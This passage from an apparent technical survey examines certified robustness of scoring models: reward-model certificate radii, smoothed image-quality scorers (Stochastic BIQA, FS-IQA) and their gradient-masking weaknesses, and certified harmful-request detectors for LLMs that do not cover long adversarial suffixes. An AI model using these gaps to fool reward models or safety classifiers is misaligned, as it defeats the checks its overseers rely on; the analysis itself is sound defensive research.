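The certificate doesn't limit what happens when the response changes. An exploit with A = 5 at the same distance has a radius of 0.5, so the method treats its high score as reliable. In the experiments, responses with a larger radius agreed more often with the gold model and kept their sign more often when the researchers added noise to the input embeddings (a rank correlation of 0.67). This is useful evidence about typical responses, but the noise was random, so it doesn't show whether the sign would hold under an attack.

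The closest guarantees are for models that score image quality. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise to 2,000 copies of an image, removes most of it with a small network, scores each copy and reports the median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker changes the image by a total distance of at most ε, the new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the scores for the original image's copies, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 2σ these are roughly the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The calculation uses only scores, so masked gradients can't inflate the guarantee.

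For ε = 0.36, the guaranteed band was 4% to 7% of the scorer's range, depending on the dataset. A gradient attack of that size raised scores from the undefended scorers by 5.0% of their range on average and those from the smoothed ones by 0.14%. But spread evenly over a 512 × 384 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified distance is only about an eighth of one brightness level per value, whereas generators trained against a scorer change whole pictures. Certification also made scoring about 300 times slower.

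A later method from the same group depends on gradients, so masking could affect it. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, add the noise to the network's internal features instead of the image, which preserves accuracy better. To convert a feature distance σ_f into an image distance, they use

ε = σ_f / ‖J‖,

where J is the matrix of the features' derivatives with respect to the pixels and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches a small change. This assumes that the features change in a straight line. With σ_f = 0.1, a derivative norm of 0.002 gives a certified distance of 50, or about 17 brightness levels for every value in the image. A network that is flat near the image and jumps a little further away could therefore receive a large but false certificate.

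The method declines to certify an image when the gradient's norm is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5% of images, but a misleading gradient can be larger than that. Shumitskaya and her co-authors also attacked the defended scorer beyond its certified distance with ten gradient steps. Its scores fell, which they interpreted as agreement with human perception. However, the first check in the procedure treats a score that falls under an attack meant to raise it as suspicious.

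For text, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies detectors of harmful requests, which are classifiers and not reward models. The GPT-4o detector's verdict is guaranteed against about two token substitutions on average, and the guarantee doesn't cover an added suffix of arbitrary length. The 20-token insertions in the invented example are far outside this guarantee. The limit is partly inherent, because replacing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, and the certified distances were already fairly close to an estimate of where human judgements would change. The same is true of reward models, since changing a few words can make a correct solution wrong, and the score should then change too.
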